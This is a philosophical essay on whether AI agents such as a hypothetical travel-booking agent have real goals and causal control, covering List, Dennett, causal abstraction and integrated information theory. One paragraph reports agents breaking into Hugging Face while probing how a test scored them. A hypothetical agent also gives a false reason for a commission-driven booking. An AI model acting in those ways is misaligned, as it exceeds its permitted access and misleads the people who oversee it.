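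People also make mistakes about why they did something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) argument that we often lack access to the processes behind our judgments and explain ourselves using general beliefs about how people decide. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose between faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for one they had rejected. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the rejected face. They had still made the original choice themselves, perhaps for good reasons.

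Self-reports can also be partly right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options by giving each feature a random weight, so the models couldn't guess the weights from what people usually prefer. When asked how much each feature counted, the models gave weights that correlated with the real ones at about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. The models may have learned facts about their preferences rather than observed themselves choosing, but accurate reports are useful either way.

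### What an idle or misleading explanation shows

Suppose the travel agent writes that it chose the train for its low emissions, and an engineer finds that it books the train even without this sentence. The agent's low-emissions goal may still have determined the booking before the agent wrote anything. In that case, the sentence gave the true reason for the booking but didn't affect it.

If the agent would also book the old diesel train, which emits more than the flight, its explanation is probably false and something else controlled the booking. If it was another of the agent's own goals, such as earning the commission, the agent still had causal control. A person who takes a job for the money but says it was for the challenge has also made a choice, even though the explanation is dishonest or mistaken.

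The case for control is weaker if the agent booked the train only because it came first in the search results, since no goal then decided between the train and the flight. The agent could give the same sensible explanation, word for word, whether a goal or the search order decided the booking, so we can't tell which one did by reading the explanation.

Written reasoning can also change what the agent does without giving the agent control. If someone inserts a paragraph about late flights into the agent's reasoning and it books the train as a result, the text affected the choice but expresses that person's aim rather than the agent's. When the agent writes the text itself, its own goal may take effect through the text, much as a shopper's list helps her buy what she wanted. To find out which goal that is, an engineer can remove the commission, reverse the emissions figures and reorder the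 search results, one at a time, and see which change makes the agent book the flight.

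## Are a system's goals discovered in it or read into it?

Removing the commission or reversing the emissions figures can show which goal determines the travel agent's bookings, but only if the agent has goals. Accounts based on difference-making and on control variables both assume that it does. They concern what happens to the booking when the goal changes, which means little if "the goal" is only a convenient way for us to talk about the agent.

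We can describe some simple machines either as agents with goals or as mechanisms. List discusses a chess program that considers every legal move and makes the one that scores best on some measure. We can say that it is an agent choosing among its options, or that it follows a fixed rule that leads from each position on the board to exactly one next position. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is colder than it "wants", or that it switches on the heating below a certain temperature. List thinks the mechanical descriptions work just as well, so neither machine passes his test for being an agent.

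List is surely right about the thermostat, whose rule fits into one sentence. The chess program is harder because a complete table of positions and replies would be far too long to write down, and the obvious way to shorten it is to say that the program plays the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the score to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the language of choice. He could answer that a score is only a number, and that a program can maximise a number without wanting anything. But a critic could say the same about the travel agent, whose activations are also only numbers. Alternatively, List could accept that the chess program has a very limited kind of goal, since he thinks agency can be rich or narrow.

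### Dennett's intentional stance

The method of asking which explanation works best comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up. Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is predictable in many useful ways when we take the intentional stance towards it. On this view, if we can predict the travel agent's bookings this way, there is no further question about whether it really has goals.

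List thinks many people will find Dennett's view too dependent on the observer. He keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A driving licence, for instance, is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. List also compares goals to gravity. Physicists can explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is evidence that it does.

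The two views differ on what it means to be wrong about a system's goal. Suppose everyone has predicted the travel agent's bookings for a year by assuming that it wants low emissions. Then it has to choose between a flight and the old diesel train, which emits more, and it books the train. On List's view, we may have been wrong about its goal all year. On Dennett's definition, it is less clear what we were wrong about, because the predictions were useful on every earlier trip. Dennett could say that "predictable" also covers trips the agent hadn't made yet, but that brings him closer to List's view.

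List's version seems better to me, but it makes attributing goals riskier. Behavior is evidence for a goal only to the extent that the goal explains it better than the alternatives do, and a year of ordinary trips gives us no reason to prefer "it wants low emissions" to "it books trains".

### When no other explanation is feasible

List also relies on the claim that if a system is too complex to explain in practice without referring to goals, we can attribute choice-making agency to it, as we do to people.

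This step is too quick if the only alternative we consider is the low-level explanation. Nobody can explain a storm by following its air molecules, so meteorologists use pressure and temperature, which are high-level states but not goals. Similarly, if someone replaced a thermostat's switch with a neural network of a billion weights that turned the heating on and off at the same temperatures, nobody could follow the arithmetic, but "it turns the heating on below 19 degrees" would still explain what the device does. So before we attribute a goal to the travel agent, we have to rule out simple high-level explanations, such as a habit of booking trains, as well as the low-level one.

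Infeasibility also depends on who is trying to explain the system. If engineers found a way to explain every booking from the activations, the travel agent wouldn't lose its goal. List can agree, because on his view only our evidence would have changed. But then the infeasibility was never a reason to think the goal was real, and was at most a reason to keep talking about goals until we had a better explanation. A better reason to think the goal is real would be that it correctly predicts what the agent does in new situations where a habit would lead to different behavior.

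The same question arises about Frank Martela's claim that current AI agents already meet List's three conditions. In his 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, he argues that we have to explain two agents by their goals: Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and an imagined military drone. According to List, Martela calls what they have "functional free will" and distinguishes it from "physical free will". List rejects this distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind.

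Voyager is the more useful case because people can change its situation and see whether it still acts as we would expect from its supposed goal. An imagined drone can illustrate what an agent with goals would be like, but its behaviour can't surprise us, so it can't be evidence that the explanation is correct.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scoring them. Investigators need to explain behaviour by motives like this because they couldn't predict what the agents might do next from a list of activations. But that need isn't evidence that the motive was real. The evidence would be stronger if similar agents stopped attacking once they knew how the scoring worked.

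Some critics doubt that language models have any stable states of this kind. List discusses the view that such a model is a "stochastic parrot", whose outputs merely fit its inputs statistically. If the travel agent claimed to care about emissions with one customer but not with another, we might conclude that it had no settled concern about them. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model might acquire accurate beliefs about the world as a by-product of training, since training rewards it for predicting text and such beliefs could help it do so. Levinstein and Herrmann regard the question as largely empirical.

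### Too many variables to choose from

List asks whether goals sometimes explain a system's actions better than low-level states do, where "better" means more accurately, more informatively or more economically. These standards can conflict. A full account of the travel agent's arithmetic is more informative than its goal, because we could also use it to work out what the agent would book if one of its weights were different, but the goal is a far more economical explanation. List doesn't say how to weigh informativeness against economy.

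Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, which favours causes with neither too much detail nor too little, can't settle this as long as we may use any variables we like. Woodward's version requires the values of the cause to match those of the effect, so that each change in the one brings a change in the other. Franklin-Hall shows that a very detailed cause can meet this requirement. In the example of Sophie the pigeon, we can use a variable with just two values, "scarlet target" and "cyan target". Sophie pecks at the first and not at the second, so the match is perfect, and "red" has no advantage over "scarlet". For the travel agent, a variable whose only values are the patterns g1 and h1 matches the train and the flight exactly as well as the goal does.

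The obvious fix is to require that the variable cover all the possibilities, including crimson targets and green ones. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity. It rules out the scarlet-or-cyan variable, but it also rules out "red". Sophie might peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain, so the most exhaustive cause is "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". Similarly, ecologists who explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would have to cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake". Nobody explains things this way, because a list of possible causes gives so little information about what actually happened.

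She then considers adding stability, which favours causal relationships that depend on fewer background conditions. Sophie needs light to see a red target, and perhaps moving air to smell food. The long list depends on all of these conditions, so stability seems to favour "red". But we can write the conditions into the variable for every item on the list, such as "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting variable is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as possible, but even less informative than the original list.

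| Proposed cause of the train booking | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Pattern g1 rather than h1 | Leaves out every other pattern |
| The low-emissions goal rather than its absence | Leaves out other reasons for booking a train |
| The goal, or a customer's request for a train, or a closed airport, or anything else that leads to a train | Covers everything but explains almost nothing |

Franklin-Hall disputes a claim that List's argument depends on, that the goal can explain the booking *better* than the activations do. She doesn't deny that the goal can be a cause.

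She thinks the solution must be to limit which variables we may use, but she has doubts about the possible limits. We could allow only the variables that scientists use, but then philosophers would just be reporting what scientists do. We could allow only "natural" properties, as Lewis did for causes, but someone would have to say which properties are natural.

Blanchard replies that moderately abstract explanations are best at identifying changes that would have altered the outcome. I think a good variable should also have more than one effect. If the travel agent has the low-emissions goal, we can expect it to recommend a coach over a hire car too. If we know only that it has the goal, or was asked for a train, or found the airport closed, we can't expect this, because a closed airport is no reason to prefer a coach to a hire car. This counts against the long list without assuming that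 some variables are more natural than others. Franklin-Hall could reply that we can invent strange effects to go with strange causes. So the rule works only if we choose the effects first, for instance because customers care about them.

### Do control variables reflect our own convenience?

The other limit that Franklin-Hall considers comes from Campbell. On her reading, he prefers variables that we can currently manipulate. We can change what people do by talking to them much more easily than by operating on their neurons, so we should explain their behaviour psychologically. She objects that the right explanation would then depend on which tools people happen to have. And astrophysicists explain what stars do, although nobody can manipulate a star.

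Her objection is even stronger for AI systems, because the tools for changing them improve so quickly. Before engineers could steer a model by changing its activations, they could influence the travel agent only through its instructions and messages. If control variables are whatever is easiest for us to change, better software could shift them from the agent's goals to its activations, and the agent would lose causal control without any change in how it works.

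But under Roskies's definition, a variable can be a control variable even if we can't change it ourselves. Of the four criteria that the blog post attributes to Campbell, only ready computability clearly depends on us, since a calculation that is easy for an engineer with a computer may be impossible without one. Whether a stronger goal leads to more train bookings doesn't depend on who can strengthen it, and neither does the fact that a vast number of activation patterns lead to the same booking.

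Our interests still matter because we choose which outcome to ask about. The low-emissions goal may be a good control variable for whether the agent books a train but useless for how many commas it puts in the confirmation email. Once we have chosen an outcome, whether the goal is a good control variable for it doesn't depend on our interests.

### Goals defined by their effects

Even if we settle on the low-emissions goal as our variable, we may have defined it in a way that prevents it from causing anything. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, accepts that difference-making probably answers the exclusion argument, but she thinks functionalists still face a different problem. They hold that to be in pain is to be in some physical state or other that typically results from injury and typically leads to wincing, complaining and so on. If so, "she winced because she was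 in pain" means roughly that she winced because she was in a state that typically leads to wincing.

Beebee compares this with the word "fatal". Fatal accidents cause deaths, but their being fatal doesn't cause the deaths. She also invents the property of being a "letter-maker", which something has if it is in a state that typically makes a letter appear on her screen and that typically results in part from her being at the computer. Her pet Fang has this property while he stands on the "k" key. If he hadn't been a letter-maker then, no "k" would have appeared, so the property passes a counterfactual test. But his paw on the key produced the letter, and counting his being a letter-maker as a further cause would count the same thing twice.

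If "having the low-emissions goal" just means being in some state that typically leads to low-emissions bookings, then the travel agent's goal may meet List's two conditions only in the way that Fang's property does.

Philip Pettit replies that a functional state differs from a simple disposition because it involves several conditions at once. When we explain one effect by the state, we connect that effect with the others. Suppose we attribute the goal to the travel agent because it recommends coaches over hire cars. We then discover that the same state also leads it to book trains, which could have turned out otherwise. Beebee answers that a connection can be open to discovery without being causal. Sending a speaker an invitation was a potential cause of a seminar, but the seminar might still not have happened, for instance if the speaker's train had been cancelled. Even so, the fact that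 the invitation was a potential cause did nothing to bring the seminar about.

I think Beebee is right that the functional description doesn't add a second cause. This does less damage to the idea of control than it might seem, because much of what we want to say remains true on her view:

- The particular event that we correctly describe as someone's being in pain can still cause her to wince, although it does so because of its physical properties.
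- Citing the pain is still informative, because it rules out other explanations, such as that she was acting in a play.
- We can still influence people through their mental states. If Sally thinks her train leaves in half an hour and it leaves in twenty minutes, we can get her to hurry by showing her the timetable, without knowing anything about her neurons.

The problem is also smaller if we identify the goal without mentioning the booking. Researchers can do this using the pattern that distinguishes runs with the sentence about emissions from runs without it. It isn't true by definition that this pattern leads to train bookings. Beebee could say that the pattern is then the cause and "goal" is just our name for it. But then we need to know when a pattern counts as a goal.

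### Matching the two levels

Causal abstraction is an attempt to make this precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a given computation. We start with a low-level model $L$, such as a neural network, and a high-level model $H$, such as a short program or an explanation in terms of goals. Each consists of variables and rules for how they depend on one another. We also need two translations. One, $\tau$, turns low-level states into high-level states. The other, $\omega$, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if, for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

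$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the high-level model. On the right, we translate the intervention into those terms first, then make it in the high-level model and run that. Both sides must give the same result.

One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It works out whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. They show that a small neural network carries out the same computation. Its first layer includes the numbers

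$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1),$$

which are equal only if $x_1 = x_2$. So this pair of numbers translates into the circuit's answer about the first two inputs. Suppose all four inputs are 0. Both pairs of inputs are equal, the two answers agree, and the circuit's output is "yes". Now we overwrite the first pair of numbers in the network with 1 and 0, the values it would have had if the first input had been 1. In the circuit, this corresponds to changing the first answer from "equal" to "not equal". The two answers no longer agree, and the output changes to "no" in the circuit and the network alike.

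Researchers make this kind of swap when they copy activations from one run into another. A simple high-level model of the travel agent might be that it books the train if it has the low-emissions goal and the flight if it doesn't. This model fits version A, where g1 to g4 all lead to the train. In version B, only g1 leads to the train, so whether the model fits depends on how we translate the patterns.

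| Pattern | What the agent books in version B | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Train | Goal | Goal |
| g2, g3, g4 | Flight | Goal | No goal |
| h1 to h4 | Flight | No goal | No goal |

With the first translation, the model wrongly predicts a train under g2, g3 and g4. With the second, its predictions are always right, but only because we relabelled the patterns to fit the bookings. Under g2 the agent still recommends coaches over hire cars, so we had good reason to say it had the goal.

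Agreement between the levels therefore isn't enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even if we don't know where in the network each high-level variable is. Constructive abstraction is stricter and requires each high-level variable to have its own separate set of low-level variables, as in the circuit example. But researchers often recode the network's individual numbers first, which makes this requirement less restrictive.

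### A translation for every algorithm

Philosophers faced this problem before language models existed. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the steps match. Critics argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. Chalmers responded by requiring that the system divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation.

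Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for neural networks, although their definition does include interventions and separate parts. Researchers often suspect that a network spreads each piece of information over many activations. So before they make a swap, they recode the activation vector $h$ with a reversible function $\phi$, which Sutter and colleagues call an alignment map. They replace one block of the recoded numbers and then undo the recoding:

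$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with one block replaced}\big).$$

If $\phi$ can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. We could number the possible inputs one by one, as we can with finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
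4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values the network or algorithm could produce from real inputs, the kind researchers usually make. Roughly, it holds because each layer's activations still contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set activations that lead to that output. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

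The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The third can fail in theory, but they think it holds well enough in practice. For the travel agent, the theorem would mean that "it minimises emissions", "it maximises commission" and "it prefers cities with long names" could all fit the system equally well, as long as each algorithm led to the bookings the agent actually makes.

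They also tested how easy such maps are to find. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two people is giving, then names the other. They trained maps to fit this algorithm to language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The most complicated maps fitted it perfectly to untrained models of every size, although those models couldn't do the task at all. In the largest model, the fit stayed almost perfect throughout training, including the long period before the model began to learn the task.

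One algorithm was harder to fit. It was for a different task, similar to the circuit example, and it copied the first input and worked out the answer from there. With every kind of map, only about half of the swaps gave the result the algorithm predicted. The researchers think their maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but researchers may still fail to find it.

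### Which translations should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which in these experiments could do little more than rotate the activation vector. In the largest model, linear maps fitted the algorithm better as the model got better at the task, as we would expect if the maps reflected something real in the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction in general. There is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss that information. The fit was also sometimes better than the model's own performance, so even a linear map may have partly learned the task itself.

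*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead researchers by linking causally unrelated features into patterns that imitate the variable they are looking for. In one experiment, more flexible maps let a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. A pattern labelled "low emissions" could similarly combine a preference for morning departures with a dislike of airports and still change the bookings as expected. This wouldn't show that the agent lacked the goal, because the network might represent it in some other way.

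Researchers could instead accept a complicated map only if it fits much better than a simple one, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much better it must fit. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never resolved it. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would help. If the same kind of map fits both equally well, the fit gives us no reason to think that training produced the goal.

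Testing the map on new cases seems more promising to me. A map that the researchers trained on sentences with some names mostly failed on sentences with entirely different ones. If a map merely compensates for what the network lacks, there is no reason to expect it to work on names outside its training data. But in other experiments the complicated maps did work on new inputs of the same kind, so this test is only a partial solution, and the new cases have to differ in ways that matter. Geiger and colleagues also hold that questions about mappings are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

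For the travel agent, researchers could choose a translation using only trips from Munich to Milan and then keep it fixed. If the translation is right, it should also predict what happens to coach recommendations, hotel bookings and the old diesel train when they swap the goal. If they had merely read the goal into the activations, they would have had no way to make those predictions come true. Some of the earlier experiments worked this way. In one, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent together. The result is harder to interpret if only a very complicated translation passes this test, since the agent might really store its goal in a complicated way.

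## Does control need more than making a difference?

Suppose a translation passes every test researchers can think of, the travel agent does have the low-emissions goal, and the goal makes the difference to its bookings. By List's definition, the agent then has causal control. Some people would still deny this. They might say that the goal means nothing to the agent, that a computer has no causal power of its own, or that the goal really belongs to whoever put it there. Each objection sets a stricter standard than List's, so we have to ask whether human beings would meet it.

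### Does the goal mean anything to the agent?

A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the room only because people built the thermometer for that purpose and know how to read it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, calls this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. A woman who sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has intrinsic intentionality, because her thought is about the dog for her, whatever anyone else makes of it. If there were no dog, she would be mistaken. A thermometer that displays the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken about anything.

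Keshet uses the distinction to argue that language models can't be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, and so endorse it, revise it and answer for it.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own.
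5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for saying what is true, so he thinks it learns statistical patterns without grasping what they mean. He also relies on two older arguments. The philosopher John Searle held that manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough for understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that can define them only by other symbols. Keshet doubts that images and sound solve this problem, because models that process them still rely mostly on text. Sampling doesn't help either, because picking a token at random doesn't commit the model to anything.

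An agent might control its actions without being able to answer for them, so causal control doesn't require everything on Keshet's list. But it does seem to require that the agent actually have the goal, not only that we interpret it as having one.

Even a goal with real meaning might have its effects because of something other than that meaning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would still have shattered if they had meant something else, or nothing. Ned Block raised a similar problem in *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990). If the mind works like a computer, its processes respond to the form of its symbols, and it is unclear what effect their meaning could have. The travel agent's activations likewise lead to the train because of their numerical values.

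Dretske's solution was to separate what sets off a behaviour from what explains why the system is organised to behave that way. A jay that has eaten a poisonous monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs. From then on, a brain state sets off the avoidance whenever the jay sees one. That state acquired this role because it responded to monarchs, so what it represents helps to explain what the jay does. A thermostat is different because an engineer connected its sensor to the heating.

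In this respect, a trained network is more like the jay than the thermostat, since no engineer chose its weights one by one. Suppose a pattern of activations came to make the model choose trains because the pattern tracked emissions, and tracking emissions improved the model's outputs during training. Then the pattern's meaning helps to explain the booking. Researchers could test this by training a second copy on text with scrambled emissions figures. If the same pattern still came to make the copy choose trains, it can't have acquired that role by tracking emissions. Dretske's approach also distinguishes the network from the pocket calculator discussed earlier, because we can't change a model's training history by reading its outputs differently.

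Harnad's problem remains, because the model learned about emissions from text and never measured any. But text can contain a lot of information about the world. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. A model may use these coordinates to answer questions or plan a route. That would distinguish it from an atlas, which contains coordinates but doesn't use them, and which nobody thinks knows where Munich is.

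Block's problem applies to brains as well, which raises the question of whether people meet the requirement. Our thoughts seem to mean something to us, but a neuron fires because of the chemicals at its synapses, not because of what its firing represents. Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists of and allows that something physical may realize it. In that case, we can't conclude that a model lacks it just because the model maps inputs to probabilities, since a brain also maps inputs to outputs at some level of description.

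His argument does show that sensible text is weak evidence of meaning. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two. We could test this by showing a model both statements. If it gave one up and then acted accordingly when it had a promise of its own to keep, that would be some evidence of a commitment, at least within that conversation. If it wrote a good paragraph about consistency and then broke the promise, Keshet's description would fit it well.

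### Can an agent choose if its goal is ambiguous?

MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, objects that List's account doesn't settle what an agent's goals and beliefs are about. List describes agents from the outside, and MacBride argues that meaning is always ambiguous or vague from that perspective. In an example by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Similarly, "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" could describe which desk the speaker wants to copy or where she wants to work.

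The speaker knows which she means. MacBride explains this by saying that there is something it is like for her to think the thought, and that this experience fixes its content. An agent without experience would have no settled content to deliberate with. It couldn't work out which option fitted its desires, so it would be stuck in "choice paralysis".

MacBride illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his grieving mother. The student (MacBride calls him Pierre) knows what "I love my mother" means because he knows what it is like to care for her. According to MacBride, no description from anyone else could replace that knowledge.

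The travel agent's goal could be interpreted as minimising total emissions, emissions per passenger, or the emissions figure in the search results. But the agent doesn't have to settle which it is to book a train to Milan if the train is best on all three. To choose, an agent only needs goals precise enough to distinguish between its options. If a nearly empty train has lower total emissions than a full plane but higher emissions per passenger, the booking is some evidence of which goal the agent has. If its bookings on such routes vary for no apparent reason, its goal is probably indeterminate on this point, and it has less control over those bookings.

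People are often in the same position. Someone who has resolved to live more sustainably may never have considered whether she means total emissions or emissions per passenger, but she can still choose the train. The desk example also overstates the role of experience. We can learn what the speaker meant by watching whether she travels to Walden Pond with her tools or goes to her own workshop.

MacBride acknowledges that, as it stands, the objection works only if experience fixes the content of thought, which is disputed. The main alternative is that causal links to the environment fix it, as Dretske thought. MacBride replies that one object can cause indefinitely many different thoughts. This reply is a problem for the claim that training gave the travel agent's pattern its meaning, because the pattern may have tracked emissions, the word "emissions" and trains equally well. Researchers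 would need training data in which these three don't always occur together.

### Can a computer be a cause in its own right?

*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) sets a requirement that no test of behaviour could check. The paper uses integrated information theory (IIT), a contested theory of consciousness. IIT starts from properties that every experience supposedly has, such as existing for itself and being one whole, and requires the physical basis of consciousness to have matching properties. In particular, its parts must affect one another in such a way that we can't divide it without losing something.

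Two pairs of switches show roughly what this means. In one pair, each switch copies the other's last position, so cutting the influence in either direction changes what the pair does. In the other pair, switch B copies switch A, but A takes its position from outside. Cutting the influence of B on A loses nothing, because B never had any. IIT scores a system $S$ by the cut that does the least damage. Leaving out many details, its integrated information is

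$$\varphi(S) = \min_{\text{cuts}}\ \big(\text{causal information lost when we cut } S\big).$$

The pair in which only B copies therefore scores zero, while the other pair scores above zero. If several candidate systems share parts, only the one with the highest score exists "intrinsically", meaning for itself. Tononi and colleagues expect the highest-scoring system in a waking human brain to be a large group of neurons towards the back of the cortex.

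Tononi and colleagues then argue that only what exists intrinsically can properly cause anything. On their view, if a woman raises her hand because she has decided to ask a question, the chain of causes begins in her experience of deciding. If a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises her hand while she is in a deep, dreamless sleep, the chain begins in many tiny entities that they call "dust", and no agent has caused the movement.

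Their view reverses Kim's exclusion argument. Kim thought the neurons threatened to leave the mind with no causal role. Tononi and colleagues hold that one physical basis can't support two sets of causal powers, so if the conscious whole exists, its neurons don't also exist as separate causes. They accept that we could predict the woman's movement from her neurons but deny that this makes the neurons its cause. If a single push starts two identical rows of dominoes, we can predict what will happen in both rows from a domino falling in one, but that domino causes only the next fall in its own row.

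Conventional computers fail this requirement. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer as a whole would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Running a different program doesn't rewire the chip. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports Tononi and Christof Koch's view that even a perfect digital simulation of every neuron and synapse in a human brain would experience nothing. But they don't object to silicon itself. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

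Two copies of the travel agent could therefore make the same bookings and respond identically to every steering experiment, yet only one might be a proper cause of what it books. This could happen if one ran on an ordinary server and the other on hardware whose parts affect one another much as neurons do. To tell them apart, engineers would have to change the state of each unit on the chips, record how the others responded, and use the results to estimate $\varphi$. Tononi and colleagues admit that measuring every candidate system is infeasible, so researchers have to approximate.

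The evidence for IIT comes mostly from brains. Tononi and colleagues cite clinical studies in which causal interactions within the cortex broke down when people lost consciousness. They also point to the cerebellum, which has many more neurons than the cortex but is wired in separate modules that mainly pass signals forward. People can lose it without directly losing consciousness. Researchers have begun to apply the theory's account of causation to artificial agents. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Measuring Causation* describes a project, led by Albantakis from 2021 to 2023, that used simulated agents with neural networks to develop a way of distinguishing freely chosen actions from others.

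If the findings about brains support IIT, they support it as a theory of consciousness. The claim that unconscious things can't be causes comes from the theory's account of existence, not from those findings. On that account, strangely, a rock that rolls down a hill and wrecks an empty car has not properly caused the damage. Tononi and colleagues don't object to our saying that it did. They call the rock an "extrinsic" cause and accept that we can identify such causes by careful analysis.

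This concession gives List most of what he needs. If an engineer removes the low-emissions goal and the travel agent books the flight instead, the goal was at least an extrinsic cause of the original booking, as the rock is of the damage. List asks whether the goal makes a difference, and IIT gives no reason to doubt that it can. If IIT is right about existence, waking people have a kind of causal power that today's computers lack. Whether to reserve "control" for that power is then partly a decision about how to use the word.

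### Do agents have to be alive?

Some people think that control belongs to living things. List mentions Farnsworth's argument that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts exist both for and by means of one another. A bacterium is a simple Kantian whole. Its parts continually rebuild one another, and it dies if it can't find food, so sugar is good for the bacterium itself. The travel agent has nothing similar at stake, because even if it books the wrong ticket, its power stays on and technicians still replace its broken chips.

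Potter (2025) argues in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* that living things themselves, and not only their parts, cause what they do. He draws on thermodynamics and systems biology. He treats control as a matter of degree, so someone with an addiction still has some control over her behaviour and gains more as she recovers. He also argues that behaviour depends mainly on what is meaningful to an organism, not on the biochemical details that realize this meaning, which is close to what List and Menzies say about intentions. But he doesn't think being alive is enough for control. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support some biologists' claim, taken literally, that organisms purposively control their own development.

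The biological view and IIT both exclude today's AI systems, but they disagree about other cases.

| System | Can it properly cause things, according to IIT? | Does it maintain itself, as the biological view requires? |
|---|---|---|
| A waking person | Yes | Yes |
| A person's body in dreamless sleep | No | Yes |
| An artificial brain wired like a human one | Yes | Only if it also repairs and sustains itself |
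| An ordinary server running a language model | No | No |

We would check whether an AI system met the biological requirement by looking at what keeps it running. An agent that bought its own computing time with money it had earned would come a little closer to meeting it, because bad decisions could end its existence, but it would still depend on people to make its chips.

Human beings meet this requirement, but our control probably doesn't depend on it. A hunger striker controls her refusal to eat, although she is acting against her own survival. A patient kept alive by a ventilator, dialysis and nurses can still decide whether to accept further treatment. A defender of the requirement could say that neither woman would care about anything if she weren't a living being with needs. That may be true of how creatures come to have goals, but it doesn't show that a system which already had a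 goal would need to maintain itself to act on it.

### If someone else supplied the goal

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that an agent isn't free if factors beyond its control determine what it does. Buckareff (2025) sets out the argument in detail in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In each of four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as acting on his own desires and deliberating in a way that responds to reasons. The cases differ only in what determines his decision, and each has a rough counterpart in the travel agent.

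| What determines Plum's decision | Counterpart for the travel agent |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish | An employee strengthens the low-emissions goal just before the agent compares the options |
| Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time | Developers train the model to prefer low emissions |
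| A strict upbringing at home and in his community made him selfish | Feedback from many users gradually produces the preference |
| He is an ordinary person in a deterministic world | The preference arises as a by-product of learning to predict text |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible even when he is an ordinary person, and that neither is anyone else if determinism is true. So by Pereboom's argument, someone who says that the travel agent lacks control *because* developers trained it has reason to say that people lack control because of their upbringing.

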